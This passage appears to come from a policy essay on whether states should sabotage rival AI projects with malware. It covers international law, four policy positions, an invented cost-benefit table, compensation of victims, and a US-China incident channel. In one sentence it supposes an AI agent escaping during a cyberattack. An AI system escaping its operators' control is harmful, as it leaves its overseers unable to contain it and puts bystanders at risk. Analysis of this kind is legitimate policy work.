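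Countries that have joined the 1977 treaty containing many of these rules must also check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its armed forces conduct their own legal reviews. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* examines whether malware counts as a weapon.

MAIM is meant to avoid war, so much of the sabotage would happen in peacetime, when the law is less settled. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Many governments decide whether a cyberattack counts as force by its scale and effects, so wrecking a data centre's equipment could qualify, while quietly spoiling a training run probably would not. France holds that milder intrusions can still violate a country's sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that a separate rule against such violations exists.

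Hendrycks and Khoja describe threatened sabotage as proportionate self-defence against a bid for total power. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many states think this includes an attack that is about to happen. A training run that may lead to a weapon months or years later fits neither case well. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger.

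A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it was the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the act seriously harms an essential interest of the other states involved. Malware that closed a neutral country's hospitals would therefore be difficult to excuse.

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law. They should also try to stop malicious tools from spreading and encourage people to report software flaws. A large secret stock of exploits for use against AI projects would be hard to reconcile with those aims. But the norms carry no penalties, and Russia released NotPetya two years after agreeing to them.

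Some states have set limits on their own cyber operations. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which conducts the country's offensive cyber operations, publicly committed to being accountable, precise and calibrated. Calibration means considering an operation's likely effects beforehand, including the risk of escalation. These principles are sensible for AI sabotage too, but the force's operations are secret, so the public cannot tell how well it follows them.

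### Four positions on sabotage

The most cautious position is to rule out sabotage of AI projects. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Both countries would also hide, disperse and protect their AI systems so that an attack would achieve little. In another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making AI systems more resilient.

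If both sides kept a promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects, nobody would need tools built for that purpose. But they would still spy on each other, and the access they gained could also be used for sabotage, so neither could be sure the other had kept its word. Ruling out sabotage would also leave no way short of war to stop a government that ignored warnings that it was about to lose control of its AI. If AI developers dispersed their work among ordinary data centres, any later attack would be more likely to hit the centres' other customers.

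A state could instead allow only contained tools, with a narrow target check and no means of spreading beyond the project's own network. This is the easiest kind of sabotage to reconcile with the ban on indiscriminate attacks and with Britain's principles. But such tools may take too long to prepare against a fast-moving project, and others could still copy the exploit.

A threat of cyber sabotage requires a working tool, even if nobody ever has to carry the threat out. A state cannot display an exploit the way it can parade a missile, because a rival that sees the exploit will patch the flaw. The threatening state therefore has to keep its exploits secret, perhaps for years, and may have to hide malware in the rival's systems in advance. A rival that finds the malware cannot easily tell whether it is a deterrent or the start of an attack.

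Threatening sabotage without carrying it out avoids most spillover, but thieves can still steal the exploits behind the threat, as they stole EternalBlue. Threats that do not depend on malware avoid this problem because there is no code to steal. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would have wide economic costs.

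At the other extreme, a government that believed a project threatened humanity's survival might accept any amount of spillover. Hendrycks and colleagues do not defend this position, and many of their proposals would limit the damage. But a reader who accepts their account of the stakes could easily reach it, because a few billion dollars of damage is small compared with human extinction.

More spillover does not necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed. NotPetya did far more damage than Stuxnet, but as a Windows worm it would have left most AI clusters running. A government should accept extra harm to bystanders only if the attack also becomes more likely to stop the project. Any government can also claim that its survival is at stake, even one that only fears falling behind.

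### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows where these positions differ. The net benefit of an attack is the chance of success, times the chance that the intelligence is right, times the value of the delay, minus the expected harm from spillover, copying and escalation.

Suppose a state is considering an attack that would delay a rival's AI project by six months. The delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, by 0.1 percentage points, so it would be worth $100 billion. If the attack has a 30 per cent chance of success and the intelligence behind it is certain to be right, the expected benefit is $30 billion.

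Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the malware escapes and does $10 billion of damage, the highest common estimate for NotPetya, and a one-in-ten chance that someone copies it and does the same amount of damage again. The expected costs are then $2 billion for spillover and $1 billion for copying. The table shows the results of changing these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Expected benefit | Spillover and copying | Escalation | Net result |
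|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $30 billion | $3 billion | none | +$27 billion |
| A NotPetya-sized loss is certain | $30 billion | $11 billion | none | +$19 billion |
| Only a 2 per cent chance of success | $2 billion | $3 billion | none | −$1 billion |
| A 10 per cent chance of success, and a one-in-four chance that the intelligence is right | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | none | −$0.5 billion |
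| A 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion war | $30 billion | $3 billion | $100 billion | −$73 billion |

If the stakes are high enough, the attack is worthwhile even if a second NotPetya is certain. It is not worthwhile if success is unlikely, or if success is moderately doubtful and intelligence is poor. Escalation changes the result most. Even a 0.27 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion war would cancel the original net benefit of $27 billion.

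For a similar case, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence.

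His 60 per cent chance of a successful delay covers everything from malware to missiles and nuclear weapons, so a lower figure is reasonable for malware alone. He also gives a 40 per cent chance that the United States would not back down. If one in 150 of those confrontations led to a war costing $10 trillion, the expected loss would cancel the $27 billion.

Spillover therefore matters most when it makes escalation more likely. In the example, malware that damages hospitals might directly cause $10 billion of harm. If it also raised the chance of war by half a percentage point, the expected harm would rise by another $50 billion. So even a government that cared only about its own safety would have good reason to contain its tools.

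The value of the delay is the most doubtful number. If a six-month delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the expected benefit would fall from $30 billion to $0.3 billion, well below the cost of spillover and copying. The delay could even make a catastrophe more likely, if the developer resumed work in greater secrecy and skipped safety tests to catch up. The delay is worth most if somebody uses it, for example, to negotiate an agreement or make the AI safer.

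A state that needs a longer delay will probably have to attack repeatedly. If each successful attack delays the project by six months, a three-year delay takes six of them. If each has a one-in-five chance of causing a NotPetya-sized accident, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 per cent. Later attacks would probably succeed less often, because the victim would have improved its defences.

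### Who would pay for the damage?

The formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. If the danger is that a developer will lose control of its AI, everyone gains from a successful delay, including the companies and hospitals that the malware damages. If the danger is only that one country will dominate another, most of the benefit goes to the attacker and its allies. A shipping company in a neutral country might then lose $300 million to preserve a balance of power that makes little difference to it. An attacker that counts the catastrophe it might prevent but leaves out losses abroad will attack too often.

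Compensating the victims would be a partial answer. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage, and a government that expected a benefit of $30 billion could afford to pay victims $10 billion. But paying would reveal who was responsible, so a covert attacker is unlikely to do it. The victims' insurance might not cover an attack by a state. Money would also do little for a patient whose cancer treatment came too late.

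### Could Washington and Beijing warn each other?

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel that could, in principle, carry a warning about escaped malware. The White House described it as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). The two governments also set up regular talks, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

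As of 12 November, the United States and China were still developing a channel to alert each other to serious incidents involving their own AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). An AI agent that escaped during a cyberattack might qualify, but ordinary sabotage malware probably would not unless the governments agreed to a broader definition.

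A broader definition would not remove the attacker's main reason to stay silent, which is that a warning would amount to admitting the attack. The attacker would also have to describe the malware well enough for the other side to stop it, which might help the other side copy it. The United States and Russia agreed on a similar communications link for cyber incidents in 2013. The United States reportedly used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, but Russia is not known to have used it in 2017 to warn about NotPetya.

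The channel could be more useful to a victim. If a Chinese data centre failed mysteriously during a crisis, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. Beijing might not believe an American denial, but the conversation would at least gain some time. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That habit would help here because officials who already know each other are more likely to believe that a tool escaped by accident.

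Warnings are also less useful when malware spreads quickly. A warning could have helped many owners protect their computers from Stuxnet, which spread over months, but NotPetya spread too quickly for officials to stop it with a warning.

A channel between two governments also leaves out victims in other countries, such as Maersk in Denmark. An attacker that lost control of a tool could still help those victims by reporting the flaw the tool exploits to the software's maker, anonymously if necessary.
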